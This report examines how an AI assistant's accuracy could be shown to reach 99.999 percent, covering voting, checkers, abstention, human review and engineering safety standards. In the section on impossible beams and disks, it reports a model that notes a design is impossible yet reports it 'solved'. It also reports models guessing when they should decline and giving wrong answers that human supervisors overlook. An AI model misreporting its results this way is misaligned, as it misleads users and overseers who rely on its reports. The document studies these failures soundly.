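The size of the time step, the interval between one calculated position and the next, can produce any of these. If a user asks for steps of two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), steps of one only waste computing time, while steps of ten make the simulation crash. With steps of three, the simulation finishes normally but the physics is wrong, so a user is least likely to notice this mistake.

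Park and colleagues ran Paimon 30 times to calculate how fast lithium ions move through a battery fluid, using three solvents. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent errors.

| Definition of failure | Failures in 30 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 8 | 27% |
| A wrong result that looks normal | 4 | 13% |
| A crash or an absurd result | 0 | 0% |

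A laboratory that watched only for crashes would think the system had a perfect record. Park and colleagues also ran a simpler system for comparison, in which a single agent did everything. The laboratory would underestimate that system's failures even more, because it made one loud error and 12 silent ones, giving a visible failure rate of 3 percent and a real one of 43 percent.

In four of Paimon's eight faulty runs, the result had not quite settled, and the written procedure required a longer simulation. Three of the reports warned the user about this, and the experts classed those errors as benign. The fourth report left the warning out, which made the error silent. All four runs breached the requirement, but only the fourth counts as a failure if benign errors are excluded.

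Precise requirements also make marking more accurate. Park and colleagues had a model check the simulation scripts against yes-or-no questions, such as whether the time step was one femtosecond. The model reached the same verdict as human experts on all 134 scripts that both examined. No grader in the legal studies was nearly as accurate, presumably because each of these questions has a definite answer in the script. By the rule of three, though, 134 agreements only show that the model and the experts disagree on less than about 2 percent of scripts. The model can also miss mistakes that the questions don't cover.

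### Conditions that nobody listed

Even perfect marking can't reveal errors on kinds of queries that the test leaves out. Suppose 99.9 percent of the pharmacy's queries resemble those in the test, and the assistant answers all of them correctly. The other 0.1 percent, or one query a day, are unlike anything in the test, such as a photograph of a foreign prescription or a question about a drug released last week. If the assistant fails on 1 percent of these, it will give one wrong answer every 100 days, or one in 100,000 queries (0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001), which is the most that 99.999 percent accuracy allows.

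If the chain draws its test queries at random from its own records, unusual ones appear in their true proportion without anyone having to list them. But the records don't cover drugs introduced after the draw, or show how patients will phrase their questions once they know a machine is answering. Only monitoring after release can detect these changes (see "Accepting a system for use"). An entirely new service has no records to draw from.

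For such cases, Wiesbrock proposes building a statistical model of the operating conditions and drawing the tests from it. For a driverless train, the tester proceeds as follows.

1. She lists what the system can encounter, such as signals, people and weather, and the properties of each.
2. She divides each property into classes, for example calm, weak, moderate and strong wind.
3. She gives each class a probability, from official statistics where they exist.
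4. She describes how properties depend on one another with simple functions, for instance that cold is more likely in winter. This saves her from having to fill in a probability for every combination.
5. A program works out the probabilities of the combinations and draws test cases accordingly.

For the pharmacy, the properties might be the patient's age, the number of medicines, kidney function and the language of the question. The method's main attraction is that it makes the tester write down her assumptions, so a pharmacist can object that the tester has included too few elderly patients. A customer can also write the model into a contract, so that both sides know which conditions a promised accuracy refers to. If the chain already has test results from a different mix of queries, it can reweight them to fit the model.

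The classes should be fine enough that the system fails about equally often on everything within a class. Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly achieve this systematically, but he argues that a rough model is better than none. That is reasonable at 90 or 99 percent accuracy, but at 99.999 percent the result can depend on the probability of a single rare class. For example, if queries about patients with severe kidney disease are estimated to make up 0.1 percent of all queries but actually make up 0.2 percent, and the assistant fails on 1 percent of them, they will cause two failures per 100,000 queries instead of one.

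Ten properties with five classes each give almost ten million combinations, so a test of 300,000 queries would leave most of them out. Anything the tester didn't think of also has zero probability in her model, so the foreign prescription is still missing from the test.

### The cost of marking

A test of 99.999 percent accuracy takes 300,000 answers, provided none of them is wrong (see "How many tests a 99.999 percent claim needs"). If an expert needs ten minutes to mark each one, the marking would take 50,000 hours, or 25 people working full time for a year, and cost $2.7 million at GDPval's median wage. *LexRubric* reports paying its legal experts about $1.50 per answer, which would reduce the total to $450,000, but they were using a ready-made marking scheme. If two experts mark every answer and a third settles the 5 percent on which they disagree, the work rises to 102,500 hours.

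A model can mark every answer and leave experts to recheck only those it flags. For a system that just meets the target, this takes experts about 50 hours instead of 50,000, as in the earlier example. But the result depends on how reliably the grading model catches failures, and someone has to measure that. One way is to have experts mark the answers that the grader passed. To show that fewer than one in 100,000 of those are wrong, they would have to mark 300,000 of them, which would take the same 50,000 hours.

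A cheaper way to test the grader is to plant errors. An expert writes 300 wrong answers and mixes them in with the assistant's. If the grader catches all 300, the chain can be 95 percent confident that the grader catches at least 99 percent of errors like these. This result covers only the kinds of error the expert thought to plant. A grader that spots every doubled dose may still approve an answer based on an outdated drug interaction rule, and if the expert learned the same rule, she won't plant that error.

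## Ways to lower the error rate

An assistant that gets one prescription query in 100 wrong has to cut its error rate by a factor of 1,000 to reach 99.999 percent accuracy. The simplest approach is to ask the model the same question several times and take the majority answer.

Suppose the model answers three times, each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and errors are independent. In the worst case, wrong answers always agree with each other, so the vote goes wrong whenever at least two of the three answers are wrong. The chance of that is

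3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03 percent. Every two further answers cut the error rate by another factor of about 30.

Suppose a model gets 1 percent of queries wrong, and one error in ten has a common cause, such as an outdated rule about a drug interaction that the model learned in training. The model repeats this kind of error in every answer to the same query, so voting can't remove it. These errors affect 0.1 percent of queries, and voting can reduce only the other 0.9 percent.

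| Answers per query | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if one error in ten is common to all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.00099% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

If errors were independent, voting among five answers would be just enough for 99.999 percent accuracy. But if the answers share a tenth of their errors, adding more answers can't lower the error rate below 0.1 percent, which is a hundred times too high. Voting alone can get this assistant to 99.999 percent only if fewer than one in 1,000 of its errors are shared.

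### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors by having separate people write the same program and using the output that most of the programs produced. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says that people have begun to try it again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce.

The best-known test of the idea is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a 28th program they had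 good reason to trust.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about one in 1,400. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The published counts are enough to calculate how well three of these programs would have done by voting, averaged over every possible trio. The last row below assumes that two failing programs always outvote the third.

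| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | 1.1 |
| Majority of three, given the actual joint failures | 37 |

Voting would have cut failures about 19-fold, but it would have cut them more than 600-fold if failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would have credited the average trio with better than 99.999 percent reliability, which allows ten failures per million. The average trio actually failed almost four times that often.

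The common errors came from parts of the problem that were hard for everybody. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. At least two programmers missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

One objection is that the programmers were students and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson reply that the programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the common errors. They limit their conclusion to this one problem and do not claim that voting never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics' claims about it were inaccurate. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990)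 suggests that small changes in how the programmers work would not greatly reduce common failures.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A pharmacy chain could put each query to models from several companies, but the models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent.

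Models from the same company agreed with each other more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, a vote among them may therefore correct a smaller share of the errors that remain. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, and this will happen most often with the best models.

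A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The vote also gave the weakest model as much weight as the strongest, so a better mix of models might have scored higher.

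Voting among models cannot produce the right answer to a question if none of them gives it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, so no vote among those models could have brought the failure rate below about 1.3 percent. That is more than a thousand times the rate that 99.999 percent accuracy allows, though the models are old and some of the answer keys may be wrong.

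Disagreement between two answers can also flag a possible error. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 in which two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their results differ too much. Around Gothenburg, railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed. If the pharmacy assistant answered every query twice and passed disagreements to a pharmacist, the pharmacist would get about 18 of the 1,000 daily queries. If the two answers shared a tenth of their errors, about 0.11 percent of queries would still get the same wrong answer twice. That is slightly better than a vote of three, but it takes up the pharmacist's time.

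### A vote on every small step

Voting works best when each step is so small that the model rarely gets it wrong and has few ways to do so. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Earlier models that tried to write out the whole solution usually managed only five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

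Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, prompts OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. When models added long lists of numbers, old mistakes made new ones more likely, but that can't happen here because the prompt leaves out the rest of the history.

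The system keeps asking for answers to the same step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, there is only one wrong alternative, and errors are independent, the right answer wins with probability

*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in 1,000 moves, which gives the following results.

| Lead required | Error rate per move | Chance of solving the puzzle without an error |
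|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. If the moves count as independent tests, the rule of three puts its error rate per move below one in 350,000 with 95 percent confidence, which is better than 99.999 percent accuracy per step. However, the system attempted only one whole puzzle, and a system that fails on half of such puzzles would still solve a single one half the time.

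Errors were not fully independent even here. Meyerson and colleagues first ran 10,000 random steps twice and found no step that went wrong both times. But each run would have contained only about ten errors, so the test could easily have missed recurring errors even if they made up a tenth of the total. In the full run, one step took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, far more steps than expected got wrong answers in both of the first two votes.

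The system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 percent of the time, perhaps a hundred times as often as shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number of steps that went wrong repeatedly.

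Voting depends on the right answer being the most likely one at every step. If a model gets a step right 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers its chance of getting the step right to 23 percent. Voting therefore does not correct a model's systematic failures and can make them more likely.

It also depends on steps small enough that separate answers can match exactly. If every call had to produce 1,000 moves, with an error rate of 1 percent per move, two complete answers would hardly ever agree. Solving the puzzle would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per call, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

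Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known strategy, which they supplied. They have also begun testing a version in which models split up the task themselves, with promising results on multiplying long numbers.

Some of the pharmacy assistant's work has the right form. When it reads a patient's weight from the record or multiplies that weight by a dose per kilogram, any two correct answers will be identical. Deciding whether an old man's dizziness is a reason to withhold his tablets does not have this form, because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter, and two good answers may recommend different things.

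### Checking against something outside the model

A vote only compares a model's answers with each other. A separate checker can catch a mistake that all the answers share, and its error messages can help the model correct it. LaVoie and colleagues used such a checker to translate plain English descriptions into SysMLv2, a formal language for describing engineered systems such as vehicles or medical devices. A model writes a file, and a program that engineers use in practice checks it against the rules of the language. The model then gets the list of errors and tries again, until the checker finds none.

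| Rounds of correction | Files that conform, out of 604 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 309 | 51.2% |
| 1 | 510 | 84.4% |
| 2 | 570 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 593 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 602 | 99.7% |
| Up to 7 | 604 | 100% |

Each of the early rounds removed about two-thirds of the remaining failures. When an error persisted, the model had usually left the faulty lines unchanged.

The loop succeeded in all 604 cases, from which LaVoie and colleagues calculate with 95 percent confidence that it succeeds at least 99.51 percent of the time on such descriptions. Its failure rate could still be almost 500 times what 99.999 percent accuracy allows. The cases came from four models working on the same 151 descriptions, and if each description counts as one trial, the lower bound falls to 98 percent.

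More importantly, these figures measure only whether a file obeys the rules of the language. For example, one description is of a blood glucose meter that has to warn its user when the battery runs down. A file that leaves out the warning could still pass every check. LaVoie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the files matched the descriptions.

A weaker checker would have missed even some errors in form. A common grammar check, which tests only whether the text is well formed, caught 80 percent of the faulty files. It accepted 369 of the 604 first attempts, but 60 of those, about one in six, failed the full check.

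In general, suppose a model's attempts are wrong with probability *e*, the checker misses a share *m* of wrong attempts and never rejects a right one, and the model starts afresh after each rejection. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

*em* / (1 − *e* + *em*)

If an assistant gets 1 percent of queries wrong, *m* must be below about one in 1,000 to reach 99.999 percent accuracy. A calculator that recomputes the dose can easily be that good at catching arithmetic errors, but it won't catch any cases where the assistant chose the wrong drug.

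LaVoie and colleagues compare their method with others that use a compiler, tests or a formal verifier for checking. Tests can miss faults that only untested inputs would expose. All 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment passed 200 tests, but the worst then failed almost 1 percent of a million more. A program with that failure rate has about a 14 percent chance of passing 200 random tests.

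A proof checker is stricter because a proof can cover every possible input. Someone first writes a formal statement of what must be true, for example that a dosing program never returns more than the maximum dose, whatever the patient's weight. A model then writes a proof, and the checker confirms that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The model may fail many times, but a faulty proof can pass only if the checker has a fault. The statement can still be wrong, and if it contains an outdated maximum dose, the checker will accept a valid proof about the wrong number. Nobody knows how to write such a statement for much of the advice that pharmacists give.

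### Declining to answer

Where no good checker exists, the assistant can pass doubtful queries to a pharmacist. This is called abstention, and it helps only if the assistant passes on nearly all the queries it would have got wrong.

Suppose the assistant would get 3 percent of queries wrong if it answered all of them, but it passes on a tenth of the queries. Out of a million queries, it answers 900,000 itself, and at 99.999 percent accuracy only nine of those answers may be wrong. The queries it passes on must therefore include all but nine of the 30,000 it would get wrong, which means it can miss only about one in 3,300.

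Choosing the tenth at random would leave the error rate at 3 percent, and choosing it by a weak sign of doubt would lower the rate only slightly. In the airline tests described earlier, GPT-5.2's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure only 57 percent of the time. If the assistant's confidence were no better than that, and followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, the least confident tenth would contain about 15 percent of the errors. Passing on that tenth would lower the error rate on the remaining answers from 3 percent to about 2.8 percent.

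*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models so often guess when they should decline. The explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage.

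Their more general result compares writing true statements with the apparently easier job of telling true statements from false ones. They use the model's own probabilities to sort a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. The model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. If the model doesn't know someone's birthday, it can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it will usually write a wrong one.

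A finished product can avoid such errors if the model answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this, because developers want high scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On these tests, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than a blank. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

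They propose that tests state a confidence level *t* in their instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability *p* is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. At *t* = 0.99999, it costs 99,999 points, so one mistake cancels 99,999 correct answers.

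This argument is about incentives, and new scoring would not remove every cause of false answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists it with two other explanations: a mathematical argument that no language model can be right on all possible inputs, and the tendency of people who rate answers during training to prefer those that agree with them.

### Impossible beams and disks

A model may not decline a problem even when it has the knowledge to do so. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In half the problems, the load was more than the beam could carry or the disk was spinning faster than its bursting speed, so at least one of the requested quantities did not exist. The models could report each problem as "solved" or say that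 they could not solve it. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected, of 20 | Impossible disks rejected, of 18 | Solvable problems rejected, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Opus 5 accepted nearly all the impossible beams, including some with loads 30 percent above the limit, although it calculated such limits almost perfectly when asked for them separately. On new problems with clearer wording, it accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs. In ten of those 21 replies, it stated that the load or speed was beyond the limit but still reported the problem as solved. Software that reads only the word "solved" would pass these results on as silent errors.

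When Yang and Wang asked only whether the stated load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 possible ones. A developer could therefore ask this question first and request the full answer afterwards. For the pharmacy, the developer would ask whether a patient may take a drug before asking for the dose. Yang and Wang think such a step could help but say it needs testing.

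They also tried scoring instructions like those that Kalai and colleagues propose, with nine points deducted for a wrong answer. Opus 5 then rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 9, and the older Opus 4.8 also rejected all 18, up from 5. Neither rejected a solvable disk. With the same instructions, however, Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, rejected 16 of the 20 solvable beams. The instructions also included a reminder that models could decline, so the penalty may not have caused the whole change.

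The study covers only two kinds of problem, and some of the smallest violations disappear if we treat the printed numbers as rounded. The best results are still impressive. On a larger set, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones. By the rule of three, this shows that each model misses fewer than about one in 24 impossible designs. The pharmacy assistant is allowed to miss only one error in 3,300, and it would have to catch about 10,000 errors in a row to show that it meets that limit.

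### Human review

A pharmacist who reads every answer before it goes out can catch all kinds of errors, including those nobody has written a rule for. If the assistant is wrong on 1 percent of queries and she misses one error in ten, the rate Swain and Guttmann assumed for an inspector at a power plant, 0.1 percent of answers will still be wrong. If she also changes one good answer in 1,000 to a bad one, she adds almost as many errors as she misses. To reach 99.999 percent accuracy, she would have to catch 999 errors in 1,000 and introduce almost none.

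A second reviewer who also misses one error in ten would leave 0.01 percent of answers wrong if the two reviewers worked independently. With what Swain and Guttmann call moderate dependence between them, the figure would be a little over 0.02 percent, or about one wrong answer every four days at 1,000 queries a day.

Real reviewers of AI answers probably do not catch nine errors in ten. Errors are harder to see in fluent text. The Polish examiners, for example, at first thought the models' legal judgments were sound. Yang and Wang cite earlier findings that users overestimate the accuracy of models' answers, and that larger models decline to answer less often while giving wrong answers that human supervisors overlook. Careful review of other material can fail too. Three engineers checked each task in SWE-bench Verified and still let dozens of faulty ones through.

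Over-reliance on the assistant can let through more errors than careful reading misses. Suppose the pharmacist reads four answers in five properly and approves the fifth at a glance because the assistant is usually right. She then misses 28 percent of the errors (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), so if 1 percent of the assistant's answers are wrong, 0.28 percent are still wrong after her review. The temptation to skim grows as the assistant improves. At an error rate of one in 10,000, she would read 1,000 answers a day and find an error about once every ten days.

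Review also catches a smaller share of errors when it follows other methods. A vote of three leaves errors in 0.12 percent of answers if a tenth of the original errors are shared by all three. About four-fifths of the remaining errors are these shared ones, and some will come from rules that the pharmacist learned too. If she misses half of the shared errors and a tenth of the others, one answer in 1,900 will be wrong, compared with one in 8,000 if she caught nine in ten of both kinds. One in 1,900 is about 50 times the rate that 99.999 percent accuracy allows.

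## Accepting a system for use

Tests alone can rarely prove 99.999 percent accuracy, so a pharmacy chain needs other grounds for deciding whether its assistant is good enough to use. Engineers have long made such decisions about emergency shutdown systems and aircraft software.

### How safety engineers set a target

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, covers functions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It sets four safety integrity levels, each with its own failure limit (Intertek, 2026). The limit is per demand for a function that has to act no more than once a year, and per hour for one that acts more often or continuously.

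| Level | Rarely used: chance of failing when needed | Often or always in use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

One failure in 100,000 demands is the strictest limit within the highest level for rarely used functions. Rabanser and colleagues gave the same figure, 10⁻⁵, without a unit, so their figure is a probability of failure per demand.

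Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the target failure probability for a rarely used function is the accident rate people will tolerate divided by how often the function is needed. If the pressure in a tank gets too high once every ten years, and people will accept a burst tank once in 50,000 years, the valve may fail one time in 5,000 (0.00002 / 0.1 = 0.0002), which is safety integrity level 3.

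The pharmacy assistant is in constant use, so the hourly limits fit it better. At 99.999 percent accuracy, it gives one wrong answer every 2,400 hours, which is about 40 times the rate that even level 1 allows. But only dangerous failures count. If one wrong answer in 100 could injure somebody, the assistant would just qualify for level 1. The same 99.999 percent can therefore correspond to the highest level or the lowest, depending on how often the system has to act.

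Engineers need more than an acceptable failure rate to claim a safety integrity level (SIL). According to ABB's *SIL Methodology Brochure*, they also have to show that the equipment can tolerate faults and that its makers designed each device by a suitable method. This additional evidence matters most for software, because a programming mistake causes the same input to fail every time, and a test may never include that input.

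Engineers meet strict targets largely by requiring little of each part. The valve only has to close above a set pressure. If it sticks, a separate relief valve protects the tank. If each valve fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. Under IEC 61511, the related standard for chemical and other process plants, an engineer must also assume that the plant's ordinary control system fails to prevent at least one accident in ten, unless that system meets the safety standard.

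A language model is in much the same position as that control system. If the chain's designers assume that the assistant lets through one dangerous overdose in ten, the other safeguards can miss only one in 10,000 of those for the whole chain to miss one in 100,000. One safeguard is a short program that blocks any dose above the maximum for the patient's weight. The program has to read the weight from the patient's record, because if it takes the weight from the assistant's answer, one misread number will make both the assistant and the program fail.

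### What aviation asks for instead of a failure rate

Aircraft makers don't have to measure a failure rate for their software. Their standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, down to E. At level A, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), developers have to link every requirement for the system to more detailed software requirements, then to the code and to a test. They also have to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and code without a requirement counts as a defect even if it works. People who didn't do this work review the evidence.

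Suppose a pharmacy rule forbids renewing a certain blood-pressure tablet without a potassium test from the past six months. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find the lines of code that compare the two dates, and the software tests that cover them. But a language model has billions of parameters set by training, and nobody can point to the ones that carry out the rule. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) expected that methods that analyse a network's parameters would not work well at this size, and they recommended testing the model from the outside.

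Zietsman accepts that aviation's approach doesn't work for the model itself, but wants to apply it to the written instructions that govern the model. He says these should define success, explain how the output will be checked, and state the conditions under which they expire. He is promoting his own framework for writing them. The idea is sensible, and a reviewer could reject vague instructions before anybody uses them. But a complete set of instructions doesn't show that the model will follow them.

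The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing separate guidance for AI. The latest final edition of its concept paper, Issue 02 from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), published in June 2026, adds further techniques, as well as systems that act with little or no human involvement. The agency took comments on it until 12 August. The paper is not binding, and the agency is still working on formal rules. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency has yet to reply to comments on a first, general proposal, and a second will apply it to particular parts of aviation.

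mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post, summarises the opening chapters of the proposed issue. Large language models are now within its scope, and developers could use ready-made ones under strict limits on how critical the function is. Artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do any kind of task, is outside what the agency considers certifiable. The agency also accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. Instead of tracing each output to a requirement, the developer declares the operating conditions and gives evidence that the system works throughout them. She also has to show that the training data represent those conditions.

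The guidance would let a system's required assurance level fall by one step if the system makes flying safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. A pharmacy could similarly argue for a lower requirement because its assistant catches drug interactions that busy staff overlook.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also suggests that a tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This exemption would suit many office uses. A pharmacist would meet the condition by working out every dose herself before looking at the assistant's, but not by reading the assistant's answer and finding it plausible. The agency warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

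### A function small enough to check completely

A neural network can meet a strict standard if its task is small enough. ACAS X tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its advice comes from a table so large that even a much reduced version of one part takes up over 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained small networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified versions of the system. They checked the networks on every entry and stored the entries the networks got wrong in a separate list.

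The software checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it. The best networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the original table's entries, and adding the list makes the system match all of them. For one of the two tables, the network and list together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original. The guarantee of a match covers only the situations in the table, not those in between, and the system's accuracy still depends on the table being right. Tables for the full systems can be up to 10,000 times larger.

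The pharmacy could do something similar for drug interactions. If its assistant handles 190 medicines, about as many as the Utah pilot, there are 17,955 possible pairs. At a minute per pair, a pharmacist could check them all in 300 hours. An ordinary program would then look up the result, and the model would only have to work out which two medicines the patient means. Checking all 1.1 million combinations of three medicines at the same rate would take nine people a year.

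| Evidence | From the language model | From the system around it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete specification | Rarely, since nobody can list every good answer | Fixed rules, such as maximum doses |
| A traceable design | No | Ordinary code |
| A bounded function | Only if somebody can list the inputs | A checked table of drug pairs |
| Independence from other safeguards | Doubtful if the checker is a similar model | A dose check that reads the record itself |

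Most of this evidence has to come from the parts of the system that aren't language models. For the work the model still does, the chain has to rely on results.

### Driverless cars

Nobody can write a complete specification for driving either, so driverless car companies have tried to prove their cars are safe by driving them. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far they would have to drive. Americans were dying in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure its death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

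Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation gives less than 4 million miles, and comparisons with human drivers therefore rest mainly on injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published such comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) reports 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 percent less frequent. But at the national rate, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so the study can't show much about deaths.

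The researchers work for Waymo, but outsiders can check part of their evidence because NHTSA, the US road safety agency, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Most of the dispute is about the crash rate of human drivers. NHTSA has estimated that roughly a third of injury crashes are never reported to police, but nobody can measure that share exactly, and the comparison depends on it. If human drivers had four known injury crashes per million miles and driverless taxis had 1.2, the taxis would look 70 percent safer. If a third of the human crashes went unreported, the true human rate would be six, and the taxis would be 80 percent safer.

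Critics can also object that the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or tired and people in old cars without automatic brakes. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than human drivers of recent cars. Some people drive recent cars drunk, so the study doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober and attentive driver. IBM and Microsoft had a similar disagreement about how careful the human transcriber used for comparison should be.

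The comparison also has to cover the same roads. A taxi that stays on city streets will have a different mix of crashes from a driver who also uses motorways. Rules can restrict which roads a vehicle uses. California's, as California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes them, keep driverless heavy trucks off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, except to reach the roads where they are meant to operate.

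### What carries over to office work

A pharmacy can use the same approach of counting frequent, less serious errors first. Wrong quantities and missed blood tests will show up long before the first death, and a system that often makes small errors gives little reason to trust it to avoid serious ones. A low rate of small errors doesn't show that a system is safe, because it may be excellent at quantities and still miss a rare drug interaction.

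A more serious difference is that crashes are easier to detect than dosing errors. The people involved in a crash know about it, and it leaves damage and police reports, so the taxi company learns about nearly all its crashes without looking for them. A patient who takes the wrong dose may only feel dizzy for a week and blame something else, so the pharmacy has to search for such errors.

There is also no national record of wrong prescription advice per million queries to use as a human benchmark, so the chain would have to measure its own pharmacists using the same audit and rules as for the assistant. Otherwise it will compare every error it finds in the assistant's work with only the errors its staff happened to report.

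### A record built from live use

The chain could introduce the assistant in stages.

1. The assistant answers real queries, but patients receive only the pharmacist's answer.
2. A pharmacist reads and approves each of the assistant's answers before it goes out.
3. The assistant answers routine queries alone, and pharmacists audit a random sample afterwards.

The first stage also measures the pharmacist's performance. When the assistant and the pharmacist reach different decisions, a third person judges which is right without knowing who made which. These cases are enough to show which of them fails more often. Estimating either failure rate on its own also requires checking a sample of the cases where they agree, since they may both be wrong.

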